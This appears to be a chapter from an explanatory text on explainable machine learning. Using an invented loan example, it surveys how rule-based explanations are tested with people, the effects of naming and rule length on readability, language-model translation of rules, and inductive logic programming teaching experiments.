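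The lender could reduce such conflicts by running several good theories and passing an application to a loan officer whenever the theories give different decisions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that combining models and abstaining when they disagreed reduced conflicting medical predictions and improved accuracy. This would help the applicant with two missed payments, but not Ana. Both theories give a refusal in her case, so the system would report no disagreement, and the reason in her letter would still depend on which theory the lender used to write it.

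## How explanations are tested with users

Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring programs. Researchers counted unnecessary conditions in decision trees and timed the tools that print proofs, and neither measurement required anyone to read an explanation. Researchers would have to show both versions to people like Cal to find out whether he understands "no guarantor, low income" better than a longer list of facts.

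### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations by how closely they resemble real use.

**Functionally-grounded tests** involve no people. The researcher measures a formal property, such as the number of rules, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. Counting redundant conditions is one such test, and so is any test that uses a language model in place of a human reader. These tests take little effort, but they can show only that one theory is shorter than another, not that anyone understands it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

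In **human-grounded tests**, real people do a simplified task. Volunteers might read the three loan clauses and predict the decision for an invented applicant. They don't need to know anything about lending, so the researcher can recruit more of them for less money, and can vary one thing at a time, such as a time limit. The results show whether people can follow this sort of explanation, but not whether a loan officer with 30 applications to get through would make better decisions with it.

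**Application-grounded tests** put the intended users to work on all or part of the real task. The lender would give the explanations to its own loan officers and measure, for example, how many of the system's mistakes they caught. These tests provide the most direct evidence but are also the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to measure how much an explanation written by a person helps with the same task. Loan officers might do better with the clauses than with no explanation, but better still with two sentences from a colleague.

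Doshi-Velez and Kim hope that simple tests can eventually predict the results of more demanding ones. They hypothesize that preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media may need similar explanations, because both involve a quick decision about a single case. If so, a simplified test with a strict time limit might be informative about both.

### DARPA's experiments

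DARPA's programme needed a test design that its 11 teams building explainable systems could share. The Naval Research Laboratory prepared one with help from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, whose researchers supplied a model of how explanations affect people. In this model, as Gunning and Aha describe it, a user receives a recommendation with an explanation. The explanation changes the user's mental model of the system. A better mental model then helps the user perform the task and trust the system to the right degree.

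*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) calls these links a hypothesis. They may not always hold, so researchers can't rely on satisfaction, which is easy to measure, to infer the rest. Ana might like her refusal letter and still misunderstand the lender's policy. A loan officer might be able to predict every decision the system makes and still follow its wrong decisions.

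The teams were to run their experiments under four conditions, shown here with a loan officer as the user:

| Condition | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Without explanation | The theory's decision only |
| With explanation | The decision and its full proof |
| Partial explanation | The decision and part of the proof, such as the clause that applied |
| Control | The decision of the best available opaque system |

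The first two rows use the same system, so any difference in performance between them comes from the explanation. The partial condition helps identify which part of the explanation is useful. The control shows whether the lender should have switched to an explainable system, since the opaque one may give better advice. A team that compared only "with explanation" and "control" could not tell whether its users had benefited from better explanations or from better decisions.

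The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants in total, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from 2021. The slides list several lessons:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help.
- They helped more when the system was wrong, and were particularly valuable for unusual cases.
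- The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.
- Measurements could change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

If these lessons apply to lending, a test using only applicants like Dev would probably find no benefit from the proofs, because a loan officer doesn't need help deciding a case like his. A better test would have to include harder cases, such as a high earner with exactly two missed payments, and should run for more than one session.

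The slides don't give the size of any of these effects. They cite an evaluation report on the programme's first phase, from May 2019, so the lessons may rest mostly on early studies. 10,800 of the participants worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Probably few of them were intelligence analysts or drone operators, the users DARPA wanted the systems for.

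### Questionnaires

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, measures how far users *feel* that they understand a system. Users rate how much they agree with statements about the explanation, such as that it is detailed enough, seems complete, or helps them judge when to trust the system. A similar checklist, meant for researchers who did not build the system, assesses the explanation's "goodness".

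To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped one that many found confusing. Then eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and how phones find directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30. The difference was large, but with so few people it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

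Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their test doesn't seem to fully support this. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as some errors, so a volunteer could have rated them poorly without noticing the errors. The test didn't include the dangerous kind of explanation, which is clear, detailed and false. A surrogate might give Ana an explanation like that if she was really refused for changing jobs.

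*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) concludes that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. If so, even the useless explanation that xclingo could produce, that the lender refused Ana because she is an applicant, might score higher than no explanation. According to Shymanski and colleagues, most studies compare an explanation with no explanation, which is therefore a very easy test to pass. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review that found satisfaction ratings more useful from experts than from lay people, whose satisfaction may not reflect the quality of the explanation.

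Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the eight remaining satisfaction statements together with a separate scale for trust and distrust. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), Hoffman and colleagues also put together a trust scale from older scales for autonomous systems that did not explain themselves. Suppose two loan officers rate their trust in the loan theory at 6 out of 7. One follows it every time, while the other overrules it when an applicant has exactly two missed payments. Only the second officer relies on the theory selectively, and the trust ratings don't capture that difference.

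Low ratings are still useful. If most applicants say they can't follow the letter, the lender knows to rewrite it without running a longer experiment.

### Tests of what people can do

In a forward prediction test, people see a case and predict what the system will decide. They should give the system's answer even if they disagree with it. *CoAX* (2026) describes a typical design. Each participant had two sessions of ten trials, and each session covered only one type of explanation to limit confusion. In each trial, the participant made predictions without and with the explanation, then saw what the system had predicted. The researchers replaced the system's labels with neutral ones because a label like "low-quality wine" has negative connotations. A lender might want to do the same, since people have opinions about who deserves a loan.

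Such a test can be too easy to pass. If the system approves 80% of the applicants, a participant who always answers "approve" will score 80% without reading anything. The explanation can also reveal the answer. A participant who reads that Ana's three missed payments block the second clause can guess that the lender refused her without understanding the policy. It would be better to explain Ana's case and then ask about another applicant.

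Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a variant called counterfactual simulation, in which people see the decision and say what would have to change to reverse it. For Ana, correct answers include clearing the arrears and finding a guarantor with a high income. The question is close to the one a refused applicant wants answered.

Another approach is to plant an error and see whether users find it. The lender could change the cut-off for arrears from two missed payments to 12 and ask its loan officers whether anything looks wrong. In a real example from Turek's slides, people looked for image classifiers that an attacker had tampered with. A person using an explanation tool from Carnegie Mellon University did better than the automated detectors of the time. The slides don't compare this with a person working without the tool, so some or all of the advantage may have come from the person rather than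 the tool.

The last measure is how good the user's own decisions are, which can differ a lot from how well they predict the system's. In a study from the same programme, radiologists looked at chest images alongside examples chosen to explain an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at telling whether the patient had the condition. That is a success if the aim is to understand the algorithm, but a patient would care more about the diagnosis.

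None of these tests can show that an explanation is true of the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable) from utility (whether it helps them) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer). A readable, persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful. If a lender runs its learned theory directly, the proof is faithful by construction, so only plausibility and utility need testing.

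### Comprehensibility and explanatory effect

Researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) have their own measures, which are based on performance and not on ratings. To estimate comprehensibility, they have n people from a population S study theory P briefly and then classify m new cases each. If person i gets kᵢ of them right, the estimate is

C(S, P) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (kᵢ / m)

The explanatory effect compares this with what similar people manage without the theory:

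explanatory effect = (mean accuracy after studying the machine's explanation) − (mean accuracy after studying examples alone)

A positive effect means the learner has met Michie's ultra-strong criterion. A negative effect means people would have done better without the explanation.

Suppose four people study the three loan clauses, and another four study only the six past cases. Everyone then classifies the same ten new applicants. These scores are invented:

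| Group | Right answers out of 10 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the clauses | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 85% |
| Studied the six cases | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 70% |

The theory's comprehensibility for this population is 85%, and its explanatory effect is 85 − 70 = 15 percentage points.

The result depends on what counts as a right answer. Suppose two of the ten applicants were high earners with exactly two missed payments and no guarantor. The theory classifies them as refusals, so "refuse" was marked right in the scores above. The group that studied the clauses gave this answer seven times out of eight, and the other group three times out of eight. But if the lender's real cut-off is three missed payments, it would approve both applicants. By that policy, the first group loses seven right answers and gains one, so its score falls from 34 out of 40 to 28, or 70%. The second group loses three and gains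 five, so its score rises from 28 to 30, or 75%. The explanatory effect is now −5 points, although nobody's understanding of the clauses has changed.

With only eight participants, the result also depends heavily on each one. If the participant with the perfect score had been tired and got four right, the first group's original average would have been 70% and the effect would have been zero.

### Who the user is

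How comprehensible an explanation is depends on who reads it, so researchers have to decide whom to test. Zhang and colleagues endorse a scheme that matches the type of explanation to what each group can do. Developers inspect the model, and because they understand code and statistics, they can also run simulations with proxy models to find flaws. Domain experts get conversation or graphics because they know when and how to question an explanation. Lay users get counterfactuals and can pick the one that interests them most.

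At the lender, the developer could read and run the clauses directly and would not need a proxy. The loan officer could ask why the theory led to Ana's refusal, and then why three missed payments count as arrears. Ana could choose between the counterfactuals "if you had a guarantor with high income" and "if you were not in arrears". An auditor has no obvious place in the scheme, but Turek's slides include policymakers and regulators as a separate group, who need to know whether the system's pattern of decisions is defensible and meets the rules.

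Zhang and colleagues also recommend a measure of trust that two of them, Yilmaz and Liu, had proposed earlier. It has three versions. The binary version records only whether a user trusts or distrusts the model. The quantized version adds a threshold that separates distrust from a lack of trust. The spectral version places trust anywhere on a continuous range. Which version to use depends on how much the user cares about the problem, how much information they can process, how well they know the subject, and whether there are standards for comparison. Users who score low on all four get the binary version, and those who score high get the spectral one.

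It is unclear how to treat someone like Ana, who cares a great deal about the decision but may know little about lending. The measure also records how much people trust a model, not whether that trust is justified.

Zhang and colleagues did not test either proposal. The experiments in their review compare the speed and accuracy of ILP systems and involve no users.

### How often researchers test with people

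Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases like "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Of these, 16 were off topic and 109 had no test with people. The remaining 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included a test with people.

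The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such a test, and the search missed papers that mention their test only in the main text. Suh and colleagues respond that even if they had undercounted by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. The counts they cite from smaller sets of papers vary widely. About a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included tests with users, but none of 23 workshop papers from 2017 did.

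A later count by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gives 11%. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but probably only one or two of those 25 were about user studies. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. For mainstream machine learning, between a tenth and a fifth seems a better estimate than 0.7%.

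None of these counts separates rule learners from other methods. But Suh and colleagues list reasons why papers had no test with people, and one is that a paper called its method explainable by design and so in no need of a test. Supporters of self-explanatory systems are especially likely to reason this way, but this assumes that the method is explainable, which is what a test would check.

People who use these methods at work rarely test them with users either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and about 12% had run a user study for the project they described. About 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, about three-quarters had found explanations moderately or significantly helpful.

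Existing tests are often weak. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as tested, 13 did not say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used college students in place of the pilots, doctors or security specialists the system was meant for. Some only asked whether the explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others asked people to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one that had grammatical mistakes or faulty logic.

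Medicine has the same problems. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) screened 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82. It excluded 84 that had no test with users, 19 that left out necessary study details, and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical training assessing a system for predicting breast cancer. In medical imaging, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review whose studies averaged 8.3 participants, with a maximum of 21.

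For comparison, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) calculated in advance that it needed 244 people to detect the effects it was looking for, and recruited them from a crowdsourcing website.

Few researchers could recruit 244 radiologists, so they often have to choose between a large sample and one that matches the explanation's intended readers. The best choice depends on who those readers are. A lender could test its refusal letters on several hundred members of the public, who resemble Ana reasonably well, except that they have no loan at stake. Members of the public would be poor substitutes for loan officers, however. A lender with only a dozen officers could ask each one to judge many past applicants, half with explanations and half without, and compare each officer's two scores.

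## How names, length and wording affect whether a rule can be read

Few user tests isolate what makes a rule hard to read. Those few change one feature of a rule, such as its predicate names or the number of its conditions, and measure the effect on readers.

### The loan theory without its names

A learner that invents a predicate cannot give it a meaningful name. The loan theory might therefore come out like this, with `p1` in place of `arrears`:

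```
approve(X) :- guarantor(X,Y), high_income(Y).
approve(X) :- high_income(X), not p1(X).
p1(X) :- missed_payments(X,N), N >= 2.
```

The decisions are the same as before. A reader can still work out what `p1` means from its definition in the third clause, but must do so before the second clause makes sense. A letter telling Ana that `p1` holds for her would be useless.

A familiar name such as "arrears" makes a rule quicker to read, but it can also lead people to believe something the rule doesn't say. The third clause only counts missed payments, but most people take "arrears" to mean owing overdue money and assume that paying the money ends the arrears. If the lender's records still count a payment as missed after Ana has made it up, she could pay everything she owes and get the same refusal.

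The theory is much harder to read if every name goes:

```
p(X) :- q1(X,Y), q2(Y).
p(X) :- q2(X), not p1(X).
p1(X) :- q3(X,N), N >= 2.
```

A logician could apply these clauses to a list of facts and get every decision right without knowing that the clauses were about loans. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) call a predicate public if every reader in the group already knows it, and private otherwise. They ran an experiment to test how much the difference matters.

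### Family relations with and without names

The participants were 78 cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had all taken at least one course in Prolog. Each student read four short programs about a family tree. Every program defined a relation called `p`, which was really grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor. With the variables renamed, one version of grandparent is:

```
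p(A,C) :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

Here `p1` means "parent" and serves as an example of a predicate that a learner has invented. Such a predicate can make a program much shorter. Defining great-grandparent takes three clauses with `p1` and eight without it, one for each combination of mothers and fathers.

The experiment varied three things. Some students saw the public names `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`, with pairs of letters in place of people's names. Each student saw four programs, two of which included `p1`. Students also had to suggest a meaningful name for `p`, some before answering questions about it and others afterwards. Each program had seven questions, such as whether `p` holds between Bill and Bob.

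Average scores were higher with public names for all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather. For that program, the estimated gain was about one and a half questions out of seven, and it depended on whether the program contained `p1`. There is therefore some evidence that public names help, but it is not very strong.

Scores differed more clearly between students who worked out what `p` meant and those who did not. The table shows average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

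| Program | Right name for `p` | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Students who are good at reading Prolog would probably do better both at finding the right name and at answering the questions, so the link between the two does not show that finding the name helped. Having to think of a name first did not raise scores in general, which also suggests that naming was not the cause.

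Muggleton and colleagues had four hypotheses about these programs:

- **Students who understand a program answer faster.** This held, with a correlation of −0.38 between time and score.
- **Students who can name the relation score higher.** This held for all four programs.
- **Shorter programs are easier to understand.** There was only weak support for this. `p1` seemed to help with great-grandparent when the names were private and the naming task came last, but even there the effect missed the usual threshold for significance.
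- **Students who take a long time to find a name tend to get it wrong.** This was the pattern for every program except ancestor, but the difference was significant only in some conditions.

The third result is disappointing for predicate invention, because cutting a program from eight clauses to three made little measurable difference to these readers, even though it is a large reduction for a computer.

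Students often gave grandparent a name that was too narrow, such as "grandfather", and ancestor one that was too broad, such as "related". Someone at the lender naming `p1` could make the same kind of mistake and call it `defaulter`, which is a much more serious charge than two missed payments. The theory would still make the same decisions, but the wrong word would appear in the explanation of every refusal that involved `p1`.

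Most loan applicants would find these programs harder than the students did, and would be very unlike the 16 computer science students in a pilot study at Imperial College London. Thirteen of those 16 answered every question correctly, and most could name all the relations even when the other names were private. The Osnabrück students also saw the program again when answering the questions, whereas the definition of comprehensibility requires people to answer without seeing it again. Their scores may therefore be higher than they would have been in a strict test.

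### Predicates supplied by a neural network

A reader who is puzzled by `p1` can at least look up its definition. This isn't possible if the predicate comes from a neural network. Suppose the lender trains a network to read scanned bank statements, and a rule learner uses one of the network's units as a condition:

```
approve(X) :- high_income(X), not unit_8(X).
```

No clause defines `unit_8`. Its definition is the part of the network that computes it, which nobody can read.

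Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) built a system like this, *NeSyFOLD*, for classifying photographs. It keeps the part of an image-recognition network that detects visual patterns and replaces the later layers with rules. For each photograph, the system records in a table whether each of the network's last pattern detectors, called filters, is on or off. FOLD-SE-M, a later relative of FOLD, then learns rules from the table. At first the predicates are just filter numbers, such as `52(X)`.

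To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the ten photographs that activate it most strongly and uses hand-drawn outlines of the objects to find which ones lie in the area the filter responds to. If filter 52 responds to bathtubs, `52(X)` becomes `bathtub(X)`. Many filters respond to more than one object, so the system can join the objects' names. In one example, a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and gets the name `cabinets1_door1`.

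Padalkar and colleagues checked the names against photographs that the rules had classified correctly. They counted a name as fitting if even one of its objects was visible in the area the filter responded to. Longer names therefore passed more often, although a reader learns less from them about what the filter detects.

A successor, NeSyViT, uses a newer type of network called a vision transformer. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, report that it could tell bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens apart with 99% accuracy using a list of three rules:

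1. If `bed1`, bedroom.
2. Else, if not `water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1`, bathroom.
3. Else, if `refrigerator2`, kitchen.

These rules make the decisions, so they are not a surrogate. Across seven datasets, NeSyViT averaged 98% accuracy, compared with about 93% for an ordinary vision transformer. Yet the bathroom rule includes nothing that people would expect to find in a bathroom. It works because the photographs show only three kinds of room, and the first rule has already classified the bedrooms. The rules would classify a photograph of a forest as a bathroom if it activated neither of the first two units.

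Padalkar and Gupta defend the logic of the rules but admit that some of the names can mislead. Of the three units, only the one for beds responded consistently to a single concept. The other two responded to mixtures, so even the simple name `refrigerator2` probably overstates how specific the unit is. This problem is common in neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that a network often has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron can end up responding to several unrelated things.

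Training a network together with logical rules does not guarantee meaningful predicates either. According to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), systems that learn only from the correct final answers can be highly accurate even when their predicates don't mean what the designers intended. The lender's unit might respond to the layout of statements from one bank, whose customers happen to miss a lot of payments. If the lender named this unit `arrears`, Ana's proof would look reasonable, but the actual reason for her refusal would be where she banks.

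A unit's name is easier to check when the unit has only a few possible meanings. The system in *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) learned rules about a three-by-three grid in which handwritten digits stood for X, O and blank. After training, the researchers named each of the network's three output units by looking at which digits it responded to. A lender has no such short list of what a unit might detect in a bank statement.

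### Longer rules can be more convincing

Both of Padalkar's systems use the size of the rule set as a measure of interpretability. The three room rules score very well on this measure, whatever their predicates mean. Rule learners generally favour short theories, and many researchers assume that people do too.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, questioned this assumption. They distinguish comprehensibility, which they define much as Muggleton and colleagues do, from two other properties:

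- A model is more **justifiable** than another if it conflicts less with what the user already knows.
- It is more **plausible** if the user is more likely to accept it as an explanation.

A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to understand, but it conflicts with what people know about the weather. Likewise, a theory under which every loan is refused would be very easy to apply, but few applicants would accept it as an explanation.

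Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules on four topics from 390 people recruited online. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules. On two topics, people had a weak preference for longer ones.

One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a less detailed one that covers all the same cases. Suppose the lender has two rules for approval, "high income and not in arrears" and "high income, not in arrears, a permanent job and ten years at the same address". Everyone who satisfies the second also satisfies the first. The second may still sound more convincing, because it describes a person readers can easily imagine repaying a loan.

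Another possible reason is that people pay too little attention to sample size. They may be more impressed by a rule that was right in two cases out of two than by one that was right in 90 out of 100, although two cases are weak evidence. Long rules often cover few cases, so this mistake makes them seem more convincing. The loan theory's guarantor clause has made no errors, but it approves only one of the six past applicants, Fay. The lender could make this clear by printing the number of cases next to each clause.

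Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, discuss twenty biases that might affect how people read learned rules, along with possible remedies. Most of the findings they report come from general psychology, and they call for experiments specific to machine learning. Until someone runs them, it is uncertain how strongly each bias affects people reading rules.

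People may prefer longer rules without understanding them better. Cal's refusal depends only on low income and the lack of a guarantor, but a letter that also mentioned Cal's payment record might seem more thorough and so be easier to accept. A lender that chose its explanations for plausibility could therefore end up adding redundant conditions, which are true but had no effect on the decision.

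### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how well people performed instead of what they preferred. They wrote the rule sets by hand so that they could control the details, but made them resemble learned ones. The rules were about what food to recommend or what medicine to give to aliens, because nobody has prior knowledge of either. Each question was about a different alien, to discourage people from carrying over what they had learned from one question to the next.

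The researchers varied the size of the rule set, both in the number of lines and in the length of each line's conclusion. They also varied the number of new concepts, and whether the rules named each concept or spelled it out every time. Finally, they varied how often the same condition appeared in different lines. One new concept in an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), is "windy". An alien counts as windy if it is checking the news or coughing, and later lines use "windy" as a condition.

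Participants chose a recommendation that followed from the rules, checked one the system had made, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the recommendation was right. Lage and colleagues recorded accuracy, response time and how difficult people found each explanation to use.

New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in both subjects and across the tasks. Padalkar and Gupta cite the study as evidence that larger rule sets are harder to interpret, which is why they use size as their measure. But the main finding suggests that size alone is too crude a measure, since two rule sets of equal length could differ greatly in how many new concepts the reader has to learn. Participants also had a dictionary that defined the terms, such as which foods were spices, and nobody could write one for NeSyViT's units.

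In the loan theory, "arrears" is a new concept in this sense because the reader has to learn that it means at least two missed payments. The theory uses it only once, so the definition takes up more space than it saves. A single clause requiring high income and at most one missed payment would probably be easier to follow. A definition is more likely to be worth learning when many clauses use it, although `p1` helped little even in the great-grandparent program, where one clause used it three times.

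These results are compatible with those of Fürnkranz and colleagues, because a long rule can be more convincing than a short one and still take longer to apply. Since the experiment was about aliens, participants had no background knowledge that would make some rules more believable than others. The experiment could therefore measure the effort of using a rule, but not whether people would accept it in real life.

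### Turning rules into sentences

Most applicants will read a rule as a sentence, without seeing the clause itself. The simplest way to produce the sentence is with templates. Somebody writes a phrase for each predicate, such as "Y is X's guarantor", and a program joins the phrases. The first clause of the loan theory becomes "The lender approves X if Y is X's guarantor and Y has high income".

The sentence is correct but clumsy, and rewording it can introduce errors. "The lender approves applicants with a guarantor and high income" reads better, but the income now seems to be the applicant's, so Fay, whose own income is low, would expect a refusal.

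Even an accurate translation of a rule can mislead readers. "The lender approves people with high income who are not in arrears" is a fair translation of the second clause. Many readers would infer that the lender refuses everyone who is in arrears, because in everyday English people often take "if" to mean "only if". They would be wrong, since a guarantor with high income is enough for approval.

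Language models can write more natural sentences. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues, 2025) tested this on rules learned from knowledge graphs, which are large databases of facts that link one thing to another. An extended version, also titled *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025), added a biomedical database from which the rule learner AMIE had produced 145,114 rules. Both versions dismiss templates because nobody could write one for every rule, but one for every predicate, or relation, would be enough. The biomedical database has only 51 relations, so writing and checking a phrase for each would be manageable, though the resulting sentences would be inelegant.

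The best prompt had the language model identify the parts of the rule, decide what type of thing each variable stood for, interpret each part, work out what the whole rule implied and then write a sentence. Three people with experience of logic rated the sentences for 100 rules on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Correctness, all rules | Correctness, one condition | Correctness, two conditions | Clarity, all rules |
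|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.28 | 4.38 | 4.22 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.45 | 4.52 | 4.42 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.67 | 4.80 | 4.61 | 4.70 |

These are good scores, and current models would probably do better, but the rules were easy. None contained a `not`, and the longest had two conditions, about the size of the guarantor clause. All three models did worse with two conditions than with one.

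The models sometimes left out part of a rule or added something that wasn't in it. In an earlier round with GPT-3.5 Turbo, there was about one invented entity for every five sentences. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues considered this negligible and did not count such errors in the final round, but they would matter in a refusal letter.

The examples given to the model also caused errors. When a database did not record what type of thing a variable stood for, the researchers gave the model three random cases and asked it to infer the type. For one rule about professional athletes, all three cases came from tennis, and the model interpreted the rule as being about tennis players. Similarly, if a model were given three borrowers with missed mortgage payments, its explanation to Ana might describe the lender's rule as being about mortgages.

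Smooth wording can also make a rule sound more certain than it is. Gemini turned one rule into "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", which sounds like a statement about all luxury resorts. But AMIE's settings allowed rules that were right in as few as 10% of the cases that met their conditions. The correctness score measured only whether a sentence contained every part of the rule in the right logical order, so an accurate translation of an unreliable rule could still score 5. Gemini occasionally added a note that the rule was "likely flawed". A loan officer might find such a note useful, but it is the language model's opinion and not part of the learned theory.

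People could not check 145,114 sentences by hand, so the researchers also tried language models as judges. In the first version, the rank correlation between the models' and humans' correctness scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.53, where 1 means both ranked the sentences in the same order. In the extended version, Gemini scored each sentence three times and the correlation reached 0.69. This may be enough to pick out sentences for a person to review, but it is too low for a lender to rely on to approve letters automatically.

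The human ratings are also limited. The three raters could check each sentence against the original rules, but Ana would have only the sentence. Nobody tested whether readers like Ana could use such a sentence to classify a new case.

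## Whether people learn from a machine-learned theory

Researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) have tested whether people can use a learned theory on new cases, though not with loans. In trials since 2016, they have taught people a made-up chemical relation, a board game, and ways of sorting fruit and finding faults in circuits. Each trial compared people's performance with and without explanations based on learned rules, as Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires.

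### A rule that students could apply but not find

In their second experiment, published in 2018 alongside the one on predicate names, Muggleton and colleagues asked students to imagine working in a chemistry laboratory. The students had 21 observations about two reactions, `q1` and `q2`. For example, `q1(ab,ac)` meant that reaction `q1` turns substance `ab` into substance `ac`. They also had ten test results, five for pairs of substances that were "exothermic" and five for pairs that were not.

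The chemistry was fictitious. A pair of substances counted as exothermic if a chain of two reactions led from the first to the second, so the relation had the same structure as the grandparent relation in the naming experiment. The five negative results included pairs linked by a single reaction, a pair linked by a chain of three, and a pair in the wrong order. Metagol, an ILP system that fills in clause templates, learned the relation as four clauses, one for each combination of `q1` and `q2`.

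The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates who knew Prolog well. One group of 22 tried to work out the rule from the examples and answered seven questions about new pairs. They then saw Metagol's clauses and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 did an unrelated task first and saw the clauses without having tried to find the rule.

| Group | Average score out of 7, examples only | Average score out of 7, with the clauses |
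|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the clauses straight away | not tested | 4.33 |

Of the 22 students, 13 proposed a rule, and only one got it right. Some of the wrong rules were too narrow, such as one that allowed only `q2` followed by `q1`, and others were too broad. The averages leave out the successful student, who got full marks both times, but including that student would raise the first average only to about 2.

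The first group's improvement was highly significant (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). Some of it could have come from practice, since these students had already answered one set of questions. The second group had no such practice and did slightly worse, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.119). Comparing the second group's score with the first group's initial score gives an explanatory effect of 2.57 questions, or 37 percentage points, while the first group's own gain was 50 points.

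Both figures may overstate what the students learned. Five of the seven questions were true-or-false, so guessing would score 2.5 on average on those alone. A mean score of 1.76 suggests that many students chose "don't know", which was also an option. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer.

The disguise also made the rule harder to find. If the reactions had been called `mother` and `father`, many students would probably have recognised grandparents at once. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can easily apply some relations when told them, even though they struggle to find them in examples. The lender's guarantor clause similarly leads from the applicant to a guarantor and then to the guarantor's income. A loan officer who looked only at applicants' own incomes could miss the clause.

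### A game in which some explanations did harm

The next trial produced the opposite result for some explanations. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used learned rules to teach people to win a game. They started with noughts and crosses, but three trials with university students, German school pupils and online workers showed no consistent effect. They thought the adults already knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

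They therefore disguised this game too. In the Island Game, a player wins by taking all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but the board looks different. An ILP system called MIPlain learned how the first player can win from different positions. Its rules refer to "pairs", where a player holds two of the three territories needed to win and the third is free.

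- **To win in one move,** take the territory that completes a set of three.
- **To win in two moves,** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of your pairs.
- **To win in three moves,** make a move that gives you one pair. After your opponent blocks it, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.

Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions, and then answered 15 more. During training, everyone chose between two moves and found out which was right. One group also saw text and pictures explaining why the right move worked and the wrong one did not.

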